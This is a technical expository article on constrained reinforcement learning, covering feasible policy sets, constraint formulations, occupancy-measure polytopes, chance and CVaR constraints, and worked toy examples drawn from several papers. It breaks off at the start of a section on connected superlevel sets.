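# Feasible policy spaces in constrained reinforcement learning

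## Safety constraint functions and the policies they allow

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost that measures unsafe behaviour, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward while keeping the cost within a limit. A warehouse robot might earn reward for each parcel it moves and incur cost for each second it spends too close to a person. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as promising uses, along with the fine-tuning of language models, where developers want helpful text but have to limit harmful text.

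The limit divides the agent's possible behaviours into those that respect it and those that do not. The difficulty of the learning problem depends a good deal on the shape of the permitted set, and describing that shape requires first defining the set's elements.

### Policies, costs and the feasible set

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that sets the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not depend on anything earlier. Each state-action pair has a reward, and the agent starts in a state drawn from a probability distribution. One run through the process is an episode.

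A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, while a stochastic policy may spread it over several. The return V_r(π) is the average total reward per episode under π. Many papers discount this total by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps into the episode by γᵗ, where γ is below one. Discounting keeps the total finite when episodes never end.

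A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a safety cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s and a threshold ξ on the expected total cost V_c(π), which is computed the same way as the return. The model predates today's neural-network agents, and later papers still cite Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the general theory.

Since then researchers have written safety constraints in many ways, and Wachi and colleagues put them into one form. Let Π be the policy class, meaning the policies from which the learner may choose, and let f be a function that gives every policy in Π a single number. The task is to

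maximise V_r(π) over π in Π, subject to f(π) ≤ 0.

The policies that satisfy the constraint make up the feasible policy space, or feasible set for short:

Π̂(f) = {π in Π : f(π) ≤ 0}.

Wachi and colleagues call f the safety constraint function. For a threshold ξ on the expected cost V_c(π), it is f(π) = V_c(π) − ξ, so a policy with f(π) = −0.1 has an expected cost 0.1 below the threshold. Other choices of f represent other safety requirements, such as a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. If a problem has several constraints, its feasible set is the intersection of the feasible sets for each constraint.

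The constraint function f takes the whole policy as its argument, so an expected-cost constraint does not forbid any single action. A policy may take a costly action whenever it can, as long as it rarely reaches states where that action is available.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) instead use "feasible set" to mean the set of states from which a policy stays safe from then on. "Feasible region" is a less confusing name for this set.

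### A problem with two decisions

A small example illustrates the definitions. The agent starts in a state where it either enters a second state, with probability p, or stops, which ends the episode with reward 0. In the second state, it takes a risky action with probability q, for reward 3 and cost 1. Otherwise, it takes a safe action, for reward 1 and no cost. Either action ends the episode. The threshold ξ is 0.25, and there is no discounting.

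| State | Action | Expected number of times per episode | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Stop | 1 − p | 0 | 0 |
| Start | Enter | p | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Risky | pq | 3 | 1 |
| Second | Safe | p(1 − q) | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each reward by its frequency and adding up gives an expected return of 3pq + p(1 − q), which is p + 2pq. The same sum over costs gives pq. The safety constraint function is therefore f(p, q) = pq − 0.25. (Wachi and colleagues keep rewards between 0 and 1. Dividing every reward here by 3 would do that without changing the ranking of any two policies.)

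Two probabilities determine the policy, so the class of all stochastic policies is a square with p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis. The edge of the feasible set is the curve pq = 0.25. It runs from (0.25, 1), where the agent enters one time in four and always takes the risk, through (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.25), where the agent always enters and takes the risk one time in four. Everything between the curve and the corner (0, 0) is feasible, including the whole left and bottom sides of the square. This region covers about 60 per cent of the square's area. The infeasible policies lie around the opposite corner, (1, 1), which is the reckless policy with return 3 and cost 1. The curve bows towards (0, 0), so the feasible set is not convex.

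### What a search needs from a shape

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members, as a disc does and a crescent does not. Lasserre (2009), in *On representations of the feasible set in convex optimization*, recalls the classical result that when one minimises a convex (bowl-shaped) function over a convex set, every local minimum is a global minimum. The same holds for maximising a dome-shaped function, so if the return has that shape, a search that improves its policy by small steps can stop as soon as no small step helps. If the feasible set is a crescent, the search may stop at one tip while the better policies lie at the other. A return with several peaks can also trap the search, even in a convex set.

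Connectedness is a weaker property. A connected set is in one piece, and the version most useful to a search requires that a continuous path inside the set join any two of its members. The crescent is connected in this sense, but a set made of two separate discs is not. The property matters most for methods that must satisfy the constraint during training as well as at the end, because they move from one policy to a nearby one without leaving the feasible set. If such a method starts in the disc that doesn't contain the best policy, it can never reach that policy. Within a single piece, a feasible path to the best policy exists, but the search can still stop at a local optimum.

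A policy lies in the interior of the feasible set if every sufficiently similar policy in the class is also feasible. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, defines the open ball of radius r around a point as all points closer than r. In the textbook definition, a point is interior if some open ball around it fits inside the set. In the two-decision example, the policy p = 0.5, q = 0.4 is interior, with cost 0.2. The policy p = q = 0.5 is on the boundary because any increase in either probability pushes the cost over the limit.

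Some algorithms work only in the interior of the feasible set. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proposes C-TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy. It measures that distance with a quantity that grows without bound as the new policy approaches the cost limit, so in theory every update of limited size stays feasible. The quantity is undefined outside the interior. Because the agent can only estimate its costs, an estimation error may push the policy past the limit, in which case C-TRPO ignores reward and reduces cost until the policy is safe again. This kind of method would have no valid starting point if the feasible set had no interior.

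The margin, ζ, is the threshold minus the cost of the safest policy in the class. In the example, an agent that always stops incurs no cost, so ζ = 0.25. In optimisation theory, Slater's condition is that a point strictly below the threshold exists, so the literature calls ζ the Slater constant. Milosevic and colleagues use "constraint margin" differently, for the gap between the threshold and the current policy's cost. This gap changes during training, and its largest possible value is ζ.

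A small margin makes learning harder in at least two ways. An agent that knows its costs only from sampled episodes needs estimates finer than ζ to tell that even the safest policy is feasible, so a smaller ζ requires more episodes. Small margins also require heavier penalties in the many methods that replace the constraint with a penalty on violations. *Penalised FTRL With Time-Varying Constraints* (2022) gives a penalty weight that always suffices in convex problems. To compute it, one picks a point strictly below the threshold, takes the amount by which its objective falls short of the optimum, adds one, and divides by the point's distance below the threshold. Halving that distance doubles the weight if the shortfall stays the same.

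### Occupancy measures

The cost in the example is a product of two decisions, and that product is what bends the boundary. A change of coordinates removes it. The occupancy measure d_π(s, a) records how often policy π visits state s and takes action a there, with later visits counting for less. For episodes without end, Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

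d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s) · π(a | s),

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t when it follows π. The factor 1 − γ makes the numbers add up to one, so that d_π is a probability distribution over pairs of state and action. For episodes of fixed length, *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) simply counts the expected visits at each step. The middle column of the table above does the same, and it is the occupancy measure of the two-decision example.

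Expected cost turns out to be a weighted sum of these frequencies. Start from the expected discounted total, the expectation of Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ). The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so one can treat each step separately. At step t the expected cost is the sum, over all pairs, of P(sₜ = s) · π(a | s) · c(s, a). Now change the order and add over time before adding over pairs. Since c(s, a) is the same at every step, it comes outside the sum over time, and what stays inside is d_π(s, a) without its factor of 1 − γ. The result is

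(1 − γ) · V_c(π) = Σ c(s, a) · d_π(s, a),

with the sum running over all pairs. The right-hand side is linear in d_π: if one mixes two occupancy measures half and half, the cost of the mixture is the average of the two costs. The return obeys the same rule with r in place of c.

Thresholds from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some papers multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ. Wachi and colleagues set the threshold on the unscaled total, whereas Milosevic and colleagues include the factor in the value itself. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 on the unscaled total is equivalent to a limit of 0.25 on the scaled one.

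In the example, only the risky action has a cost, so the constraint limits its occupancy to at most 0.25. The boundary that was curved in p and q is flat in occupancy coordinates.

The total occupancy of each state must also equal the flow into it from the starting distribution and from other states. In the example, the frequencies of stopping and entering add up to one, and those of the risky and safe actions add up to the frequency of entering. These balance conditions are linear equations, so Altman could reduce the finite-state problem to a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints, which standard solvers handle. Dividing each d(s, a) in the solution by the total for its state recovers a policy. If the total is zero, the agent never visits the state, and, as *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024)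 remarks, any action will do there. On the left side of the square, for example, p = 0, so the agent never reaches the second state and every value of q yields the same occupancy measure.

An agent can mix two policies by tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose between them, and its occupancy measure is then the average of theirs. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state generally gives a different occupancy measure.

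### Set, function and policy class

A constrained problem can be hard because of the feasible set, the function that describes the set, or the policy class. Fixing one of these difficulties may not help with the others.

Different functions can describe the same set. Lasserre gives the example of the points with x₁x₂ ≥ 1 and both coordinates non-negative, which form a convex set even though the function 1 − x₁x₂ that describes it is not convex. (The infeasible corner of the two-decision example has the same form, with 0.25 in place of 1.) The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions are equations that hold where the slope of the objective and the weighted slopes of the active constraints cancel out. Lasserre proves that, for a convex objective on a convex set, the points satisfying them are exactly the minimisers, whatever functions describe the set, provided that Slater's condition holds and no constraint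 has zero slope on its own boundary. A non-convex description causes more trouble for dual methods, which add the constraint to the objective with a weight. The combined function may not be convex, in which case the usual guarantee no longer holds.

The functions f and max(f, 0) show the same thing within reinforcement learning. Both are at most zero for the same policies, so they have the same feasible set. But max(f, 0) is zero throughout that set, so it gives no information there about how near the boundary is or which direction is safer. Because it is never negative, Slater's condition fails for it and its margin is zero, even though the feasible set is unchanged.

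The difference matters when the constraint function is used as a penalty. Subtracting 3f from the return in the two-decision example gives the objective p(1 − q) + 0.75. This is largest at p = 1, q = 0, where the return is only 1, because the credit for unused budget outweighs the reward for risk. Subtracting 3·max(f, 0) instead puts the maximum at p = 1, q = 0.25. That policy uses the whole budget and returns 1.5, the most any feasible policy can achieve. However, this penalty has a kink at the boundary, where its slope jumps.

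Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) use this freedom in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*. They replace the barrier in C-TRPO with a penalty of the form max(0, ·), chosen to give the same feasible set for each update. The penalty is defined for every policy, so training can continue from an unsafe one. The score of a training run also depends on the choice of constraint function. Cost regret, the measure in the C-TRPO paper, sums max(f, 0) over all the policies used in training, so a policy 0.1 under the limit does not cancel out one 0.1 over it, as it would if f were summed directly.

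Changing the policy class can change the problem even when f and ξ stay the same. The deterministic policies are the four corners of the square. Three of them are feasible, no path within the class connects them, and the best has a return of 1. Allowing randomisation raises the best return to 1.5, and in general a little randomisation is enough. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a paper on problems with several cost limits, proves that with M constraints, if any policy is feasible, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The example has one constraint, and its best policy randomises between two actions in one state.

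Now suppose the agent cannot tell the two states apart, so p = q. The feasible set then contains the policies with p from 0 to 0.5, and the best return drops back to 1. If the agent's design keeps both probabilities at 0.6 or above, the lowest possible cost is 0.36, which exceeds the limit, so the feasible set is empty.

The class is harder to picture with neural networks. Training adjusts the network's parameters, and Milosevic and Scherf point out that the map from parameters to occupancy measures is highly non-convex. The linear program still describes the problem, but because training searches over the parameters in small steps, it can settle on a local optimum.

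## What a survey of seven constraint types found

Wachi and colleagues collected seven common types of safety constraint, wrote the function f for each, and proved several relations between the feasible sets. In the table below, an episode runs through steps h = 0, 1, …, H, and E and P stand for expectation and probability under the policy π. The symbol 1(·) is one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. The last column shows how many of the 47 entries in the survey's list of representative algorithms use each type.

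| Constraint | f(π) | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | V_c(π) − ξ | 23 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σₕ γʰ · 1(sₕ is unsafe)] − ξ | 4 |
| Joint chance | P(sₕ is unsafe for at least one h) − ξ | 4 |
| Expected cost per step | the largest value of E[c(sₕ, aₕ)] − ξₕ over all h | 4 |
| Almost-sure cumulative cost | 1 − P(Σₕ γʰ c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ ξ) | 2 |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed threshold | 1 − the product over h of P(c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ ξ) | 8 |
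| Almost-sure cost per step, varying threshold | 1 − the product over h of P(c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ ξₕ) | 2 |

"Almost surely" means with probability one. Since no probability exceeds one, the functions for almost-sure constraints never fall below zero, so there is no margin ζ for methods that require it.

In the two-decision example, an episode costs either 0 or 1. If the limit of 0.25 must hold almost surely rather than on average, the agent can never take the risky action, so pq = 0. Only the left and bottom edges of the square remain, a set with no area and no interior, and the best return drops from 1.5 to 1. For the same cost and threshold, the almost-sure set always lies inside the expected-cost set, because if every episode costs at most ξ, the average cost is also at most ξ. Replacing an expected-cost constraint with an almost-sure one can therefore lower the best return but never raise it.

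### Three relations between feasible sets

Wachi and colleagues compare types of constraint by the feasible sets each can produce. Type A can be transformed into type B if, for every constraint of type A, some constraint of type B has exactly the same feasible set. Type B is "identical or more general" over a group of types if every type in the group can be transformed into it. Type B is a conservative approximation of type A if, for every constraint of type A, some constraint of type B has a feasible set contained in that constraint's feasible set.

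A conservative approximation excludes every unsafe policy, but it may also exclude any number of safe ones, so even a constraint that no policy satisfies meets the definition.

With these definitions Wachi and colleagues state three theorems:

- Expected cost per step is more general than both expected cumulative cost and expected visits to unsafe states.
- Expected cost per step, without discounting, is a conservative approximation of the joint chance constraint.
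- Almost-sure cost per step with a varying threshold is more general than almost-sure cumulative cost and than the version with a fixed threshold.

Parts of the proofs are immediate. The number of visits to unsafe states is a cumulative cost if each unsafe state has a cost of 1 and every other state has a cost of 0, and a fixed threshold is a special case of a varying one. The harder part is turning a limit on a total into limits on single steps.

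### The remaining budget

For that, Wachi and colleagues use a variable ηₕ, the safety budget that remains at step h. It starts at η₀ = ξ, and each cost reduces it:

ηₕ₊₁ = (ηₕ − c(sₕ, aₕ)) / γ.

The division by γ allows for discounting. With γ = 0.5, a cost at step 1 counts half as much as the same cost at step 0, so an unspent 0.4 can pay for a cost of 0.8. Here is an episode with γ = 0.5 and a budget of 1:

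| Step | Remaining budget ηₕ | Cost at this step | Discounted total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0125 |

The costs at steps 0 to 2 fit within the remaining budget. At step 3 the agent has 0.2 left and incurs a cost of 0.3, and the discounted total passes 1 at that step. These two events always coincide because costs are never negative, so the running total cannot fall. An episode therefore ends within budget exactly when no single cost exceeds the budget remaining at the time.

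Since this holds for every episode, the cumulative limit holds almost surely exactly when the limits c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ ηₕ do. The thresholds depend on the cost the agent has already accumulated, so they can't be specified in advance. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi et al., 2023), which introduced the varying-threshold constraint, allows for this by assuming that the agent learns each threshold only when it reaches the step.

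### Sauté RL

An agent that sees only its current state may not know how much budget it has left. Two episodes can reach the same state with different amounts remaining, and the best action may differ between them. *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"; Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds the remaining budget to the state as a variable z. The agent minimises a task cost instead of maximising reward. It incurs the ordinary task cost while z is at least zero, and a fixed penalty n at every step once z is negative. No separate constraint remains, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the modified task. The change also enlarges the policy class, since a policy may now act differently with 0.8 of its budget left than with 0.2.

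Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild continuity and boundedness conditions, for any finite n some optimal policy depends only on the current state and z. As n grows, the optimal values converge to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. If that limiting problem has an optimal policy with finite expected cost, the policy satisfies the budget almost surely and is the best one that does. Training has to use a finite n, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

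The experiments used simulated control tasks, with five random seeds for training and, in most cases, 100 trajectories for evaluation. In one task, the agent must swing a pendulum upright while avoiding a range of unsafe angles. The augmented versions of three standard algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) kept all test trajectories within the budget, while versions that use a learned penalty weight, and the constrained algorithm CPO, let some exceed it. A hundred trajectories cannot show that a policy stays within the budget with probability one, because a policy that exceeds it in one episode out of a hundred would pass such a test more than a third of the time. In the harder Safety Gym navigation tasks, a few of the augmented agents' trajectories exceeded the budget.

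An expected-cost constraint limits only the average cost over starting positions, so a policy can satisfy it and still incur high costs from some of them. In a double-pendulum task, CPO and the penalty-weight version of TRPO met the limit on average. From some starting positions they favored task performance and incurred high safety costs, while from others they kept safety costs low.

Sootla and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. Without z in the state, the double-pendulum agent had no measure of how close it was to the limit, left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task. In the pendulum swing-up, where the test episodes all began in nearly the same position, removing z did little harm, presumably because the remaining budget at a given step varied little between episodes. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations, but some returned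 at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. Each further constraint would add another variable to the state, and the method does not prevent violations during training.

### Expected budgets and limits on each step

The argument for expected costs is weaker. Wachi and colleagues take the expectation of the budget inequality, obtain E[c(sₕ, aₕ)] ≤ E[ηₕ] at every step, and set the thresholds to ξₕ = E[ηₕ]. But E[ηₕ] depends on how much cost the policy incurred earlier, so each policy has its own thresholds, whereas their definition of the per-step constraint uses the same thresholds for all policies.

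A two-step example, which is not in the survey, shows the difference. Suppose the agent takes an action of cost 1 with probability x at the first step and, independently, with probability y at the second, without discounting. A budget of ξ allows x + y ≤ ξ, which is a triangle. Fixed thresholds allow x ≤ ξ₀ and y ≤ ξ₁, which is a rectangle. With ξ = 0.5, the policies (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) both satisfy the budget, but any rectangle containing them also contains (0.5, 0.5), whose expected cost of 1 exceeds it. Changing the cost function does not help, because the expected cost at each step still depends on x alone or on y alone. The transformation therefore fails with fixed thresholds. With thresholds that depend on the policy, the conditions are x ≤ ξ and y ≤ ξ − x. These give the triangle again, but only because the second condition is the original budget with x moved to the other side.

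Fixed thresholds that guarantee the budget is met exclude much of the feasible set. With two steps, the feasible set is a triangle, and the largest rectangle that fits inside it covers half its area. With ten steps, the largest box fills about 0.04 per cent of the feasible set.

One can fix the theorem by adding the running total of costs to the state and counting that total as the cost of the last step. A single fixed threshold at that step then reproduces the budget exactly, although the "per-step" limit is now really a cumulative limit. The theorem on joint chance constraints needs no fix, because any fixed thresholds that add up to at most ξ give a valid conservative approximation. No correction to the survey seems to have appeared.

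An expected budget does not forbid any single action, so *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a threshold for each step, computed from the remaining budget, the number of steps left and information about the context. A mechanism outside the policy then adjusts any proposed action whose cost is above the threshold.

Surveys disagree about whether per-step or cumulative constraints are harder to handle. Wachi and colleagues call per-step constraints easier, both in theory and in practice, and recommend further work on them for that reason. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls them significantly harder, because the agent must stay within the limit at every step regardless of chance. In support of the first view, an agent can check a per-step limit before it acts. In Wachi and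 colleagues' list, seven of the eight algorithms for almost-sure per-step limits with a fixed threshold have a safety guarantee during training, compared with one of the 18 algorithms for expected cumulative limits that learn by interacting with the environment. But under a per-step limit, the agent may reach a state where no action is safe, which *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* calls the biggest difficulty of its formulation. Sootla and colleagues add that methods drawn from classical control often assume partial knowledge of the environment and a safe policy to start from.

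Wachi and colleagues document which formulations researchers use and prove how some of the definitions relate to one another. Their survey does not establish which formulations are harder, because that would take hardness proofs or a comparison on the same tasks under the same assumptions, and it includes neither. Their counts of algorithms also depend on which papers they chose as representative.

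### What the bound on chance constraints costs

A joint chance constraint requires the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state to be at most ξ. This probability is not a sum over steps, so the methods for expected costs do not apply directly. Wachi and colleagues follow a 2015 paper by Ono and colleagues on robotic space exploration and use Boole's inequality, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the events are "unsafe at step h", and their probabilities sum to the expected number of unsafe steps. If that number is at most ξ, the constraint holds.

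The bound can greatly reduce the achievable return. Suppose that in the two-decision example the risky action leads to an unsafe state where the agent stays for 10 steps without further reward. A joint chance limit of 0.25 still allows pq up to 0.25 and a return of 1.5. But the expected number of unsafe steps is 10pq, so limiting it to 0.25 requires pq ≤ 0.025. The best return falls to 1.05, and the agent takes only a tenth of the allowed risk. In general, the expected number of unsafe steps equals the probability of entering an unsafe state times the average number of unsafe steps in the episodes that have any. The bound therefore divides the allowed probability by that average. If episodes end as soon as they become unsafe, the average is 1 and the limit doesn't change.

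*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact alternative, which adds a binary flag to the state. The flag starts at 1 if the first state is safe and drops permanently to 0 when the agent enters an unsafe state. Its expected value at the end of the episode is the probability that the whole episode is safe. Equivalently, assigning a cost of 1 only when the flag drops turns the joint chance constraint into an ordinary expected-cost constraint on at most twice as many states. In the example, the 10 unsafe steps now have a total cost of 1, and the limit is again pq ≤ 0.25. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a cumulative-cost constraint can imply a probabilistic one without being equivalent to it. The flag makes them equivalent by letting the cost depend on whether the agent has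 already failed.

Two papers take related approaches. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) also enlarges the state, but adds a whole function to it, which Schmid and colleagues consider computationally challenging. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024) puts the binary flag into a linear program.

Schmid and colleagues show that when the state includes the flag, an optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic policies. The agent picks one of them at the start by a weighted coin toss. They compared their method with Ono and colleagues' bound on a simulated vehicle that has to keep its travel cost low, where the lowest-cost area is unsafe. For a required safety probability of 0.6, the exact method found a policy with a cost of 4122, compared with 5822 using the bound. For a required probability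 of 0.1, the costs were 1522 and 4113. In a fishery model with 100 time steps and a required probability of 0.75 that the stock survives, no policy satisfied the bound, although some policies satisfied the exact constraint.

The bound can even rank policies in the wrong order. In an example from the same paper, one policy has a 0.1 probability of becoming unsafe early and staying unsafe for three steps, which gives 0.3 expected unsafe steps. Another has a 0.2 probability of becoming unsafe only at the last step, which gives 0.2 expected unsafe steps. The bound therefore ranks the second policy as safer, although it is twice as likely to become unsafe.

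The exact constraint also has a drawback. Once the flag is 0, nothing the agent does can make the episode less safe, so the optimal policy simply minimises cost. The simulated vehicle kept driving through the forbidden area after entering it, and the fishing policy caught all the remaining fish. Schmid and colleagues call such behaviour "controversial" for many applications. An agent may also fail on purpose if failing has a low cost, as long as its probability of failure stays within the limit.

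For irreversible failures, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, propose counting only the cost of safe trajectories, arguing that a crashed drone's battery use is irrelevant. In their example, an agent chooses between a zero-cost action that always fails and an action of cost 1 that succeeds half the time, and the required safety probability is 0.25. Under the standard objective, the only optimal policy chooses the zero-cost action half the time and so succeeds in exactly a quarter of episodes. Under the new objective, always choosing the other action is also optimal, and this succeeds in half of episodes. The same policies are feasible under both objectives, but their ranking changes. In 1000 simulations of a delivery robot with a required success probability of 0.6, the average cost of successful deliveries fell from 21.8 to 19.7. The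 method requires the state to include the accumulated cost as well as the flag.

### Variance and CVaR

A chance constraint can also apply to the cumulative cost. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the total discounted cost to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ, and lets the policy depend on information about the trajectory so far. When δ = 0, this is the almost-sure cumulative constraint.

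Wachi and colleagues mention limits on the variance of the return, which are useful in finance, but leave them out of their theorems. A variance limit is a weak safety constraint because a consistently bad policy can satisfy it. In the two-decision example, the return never varies if the agent always stops, always enters and plays safe, or always enters and takes the risk. A variance limit of 0.1 allows only policies close to one of these three, so the feasible set is in three disconnected pieces. Every policy with p = 0.5, for example, has a variance of at least 0.25 and is excluded. The feasible policy with the highest return is to always enter and take the risk, which has return 3 and cost 1.

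Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks at the bad tail of the cost distribution instead. At level α it is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of episodes. Sootla and colleagues give a formula for it from a 2017 paper by Chow and colleagues, which for a random total cost X reads

CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(X − ν, 0)] / (1 − α).

At α = 0 this is the ordinary expected cost, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. With α = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.25, the two-decision example allows pq ≤ 0.025. At that limit, 2.5 per cent of episodes have a cost of 1, and they all fall in the worst tenth, so the average cost of that tenth is 0.25.

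When an agent chooses between policies at random, its expected cost is the average of theirs, weighted by how often it chooses each, but its CVaR can be higher than the weighted average of theirs. Suppose one policy costs 0.25 in every episode and another costs 1 in 2.5 per cent of episodes and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 0.25 at α = 0.9, so both are feasible under a limit of 0.25. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between them, 1.25 per cent of episodes cost 1 and half cost 0.25. The worst tenth of episodes then costs about 0.34 on average, which makes the mixture infeasible.

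Sootla and colleagues tried a CVaR constraint in place of an almost-sure one. They report α = 0.01, which makes sense if α there is the share of worst episodes, the reverse of its role in the formula. The constraint failed on a simulated robot arm and was somewhat competitive with their own method on two Safety Gym robots, but a significant number of trajectories still had outlying safety costs.

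## Proofs about the shape of the feasible set

Expected-cost constraints are the most common type in Wachi and colleagues' list, and mathematicians have worked out the shape of their feasible sets in some detail. In occupancy coordinates, the feasible set is convex with flat faces. In policy coordinates, where each axis is the probability of an action, it is curved and often not convex. It is still connected if the policy class contains every stochastic policy, but a smaller class can split it into separate pieces.

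### The occupancy polytope

A polytope is a bounded convex shape with finitely many flat faces, such as a triangle or a cube. When there are finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all stochastic policies form a polytope. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it with two conditions: no frequency d(s, a) is negative, and the total for every state s equals the flow into it, which with discounting reads

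Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ρ(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · d(s′, a′).

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). Adding the equations for every state gives T = (1 − γ) + γT, where T is the total of all the frequencies. Therefore T = 1, and the shape is bounded.

Every policy's occupancy measure meets these conditions, and conversely, every point in the polytope is the occupancy measure of some policy. To prove the converse, we start with numbers d(s, a) that meet the conditions and divide each by the total for its state, which gives a policy π. With π fixed, the balance equations involve only the state totals. Müller and Montúfar (2021) show in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* that such equations have exactly one solution, the state frequencies of π, so d is the occupancy measure of π.

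An expected-cost constraint adds one linear inequality,

Σ c(s, a) · d(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · ξ.

The points that satisfy a linear inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface. The constraint therefore keeps only the part of the polytope inside the half-space. Milosevic and colleagues define the safe occupancy set as the polytope's intersection with one half-space per cost. This set is also a polytope, however many costs there are, unless it is empty. Altman's linear program maximises the return over this set.

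*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) writes this program out and then tightens each constraint slightly to leave room for errors in learning. Tightening moves the cut parallel to itself, so the problem is still a linear program. The paper also cites Altman's theorem that more complicated policies cannot reach a higher return within the same cost limits than stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

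The two-decision example has a polytope small enough to draw. Let x = pq be the frequency of the risky action and y = p(1 − q) the frequency of the safe one. Both are at least zero and their sum is at most 1, which gives a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are the policies that always stop, always take the risk and always play safe. The constraint x ≤ 0.25 cuts off the corner at (1, 0) and leaves a four-sided figure:

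| Corner (x, y) | Policy | Return 3x + y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Always stop | 0 |
| (0.25, 0) | p = 0.25, q = 1 | 0.75 |
| (0.25, 0.75) | p = 1, q = 0.25 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | p = 1, q = 0 | 1 |

A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, which here is (0.25, 0.75). Müller and Montúfar recall the classical result that the corners of the uncut polytope are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. The cut creates new corners partway along the old edges, which is why the best constrained policy in this example must randomise.

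The problem stays convex under some changes to the objective. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for acting unpredictably. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that any convex penalty on the action probabilities, including the negative of this bonus, is also convex as a function of the occupancy measure. If the penalty is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight segments, the feasible set contains exactly one optimal occupancy measure.

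### The same set in policy coordinates

In the square of policies (p, q), the policies (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) both have a cost of 0.25, so both are feasible. Averaging them gives the policy (0.625, 0.625), which has a cost of 0.625 × 0.625, or about 0.39, and is infeasible.

Averaging their occupancy measures gives a different result. The two policies have (x, y) = (0.25, 0.75) and (0.25, 0), which average to (0.25, 0.375). Under this average, the agent enters with probability x + y = 0.625 and takes the risk with probability x / (x + y) = 0.4. This policy, (0.625, 0.4), has a cost of exactly 0.25. Its return of 1.125 is the average of 1.5 and 0.75.

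The difference arises because the second policy reaches the second state in only a quarter of episodes, although it takes the risk every time it does. Averaging the action probabilities gives its risky choice the same weight as the other policy's cautious one, regardless of how often each policy reaches that state.

This can happen only when the two policies differ in at least two states. Müller and Montúfar prove that if two policies differ in only one state, moving in a straight line from one to the other also moves the occupancy measure in a straight line, though at an uneven speed. The expected cost therefore stays between the costs of the two endpoints, so if both endpoints are feasible, every policy between them is too. In the square, horizontal and vertical lines between feasible policies never leave the feasible set. When the policies differ in k states, the frequencies along the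 line are ratios of polynomials of degree at most k. The line between (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1) changes both decisions, and the cost along it is a quadratic that peaks at the midpoint.

Even the size of the feasible set depends on the coordinates. The feasible policies cover about 60 per cent of the square but about 44 per cent of the triangle. Anyone who reports that some fraction of policies is safe therefore needs to specify how they measured it.

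### A path between any two feasible policies

In *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) average occupancy measures to prove that superlevel sets of policies are connected. A superlevel set contains every policy whose return is at least some level λ, and the theorem holds for every reward function and every λ.

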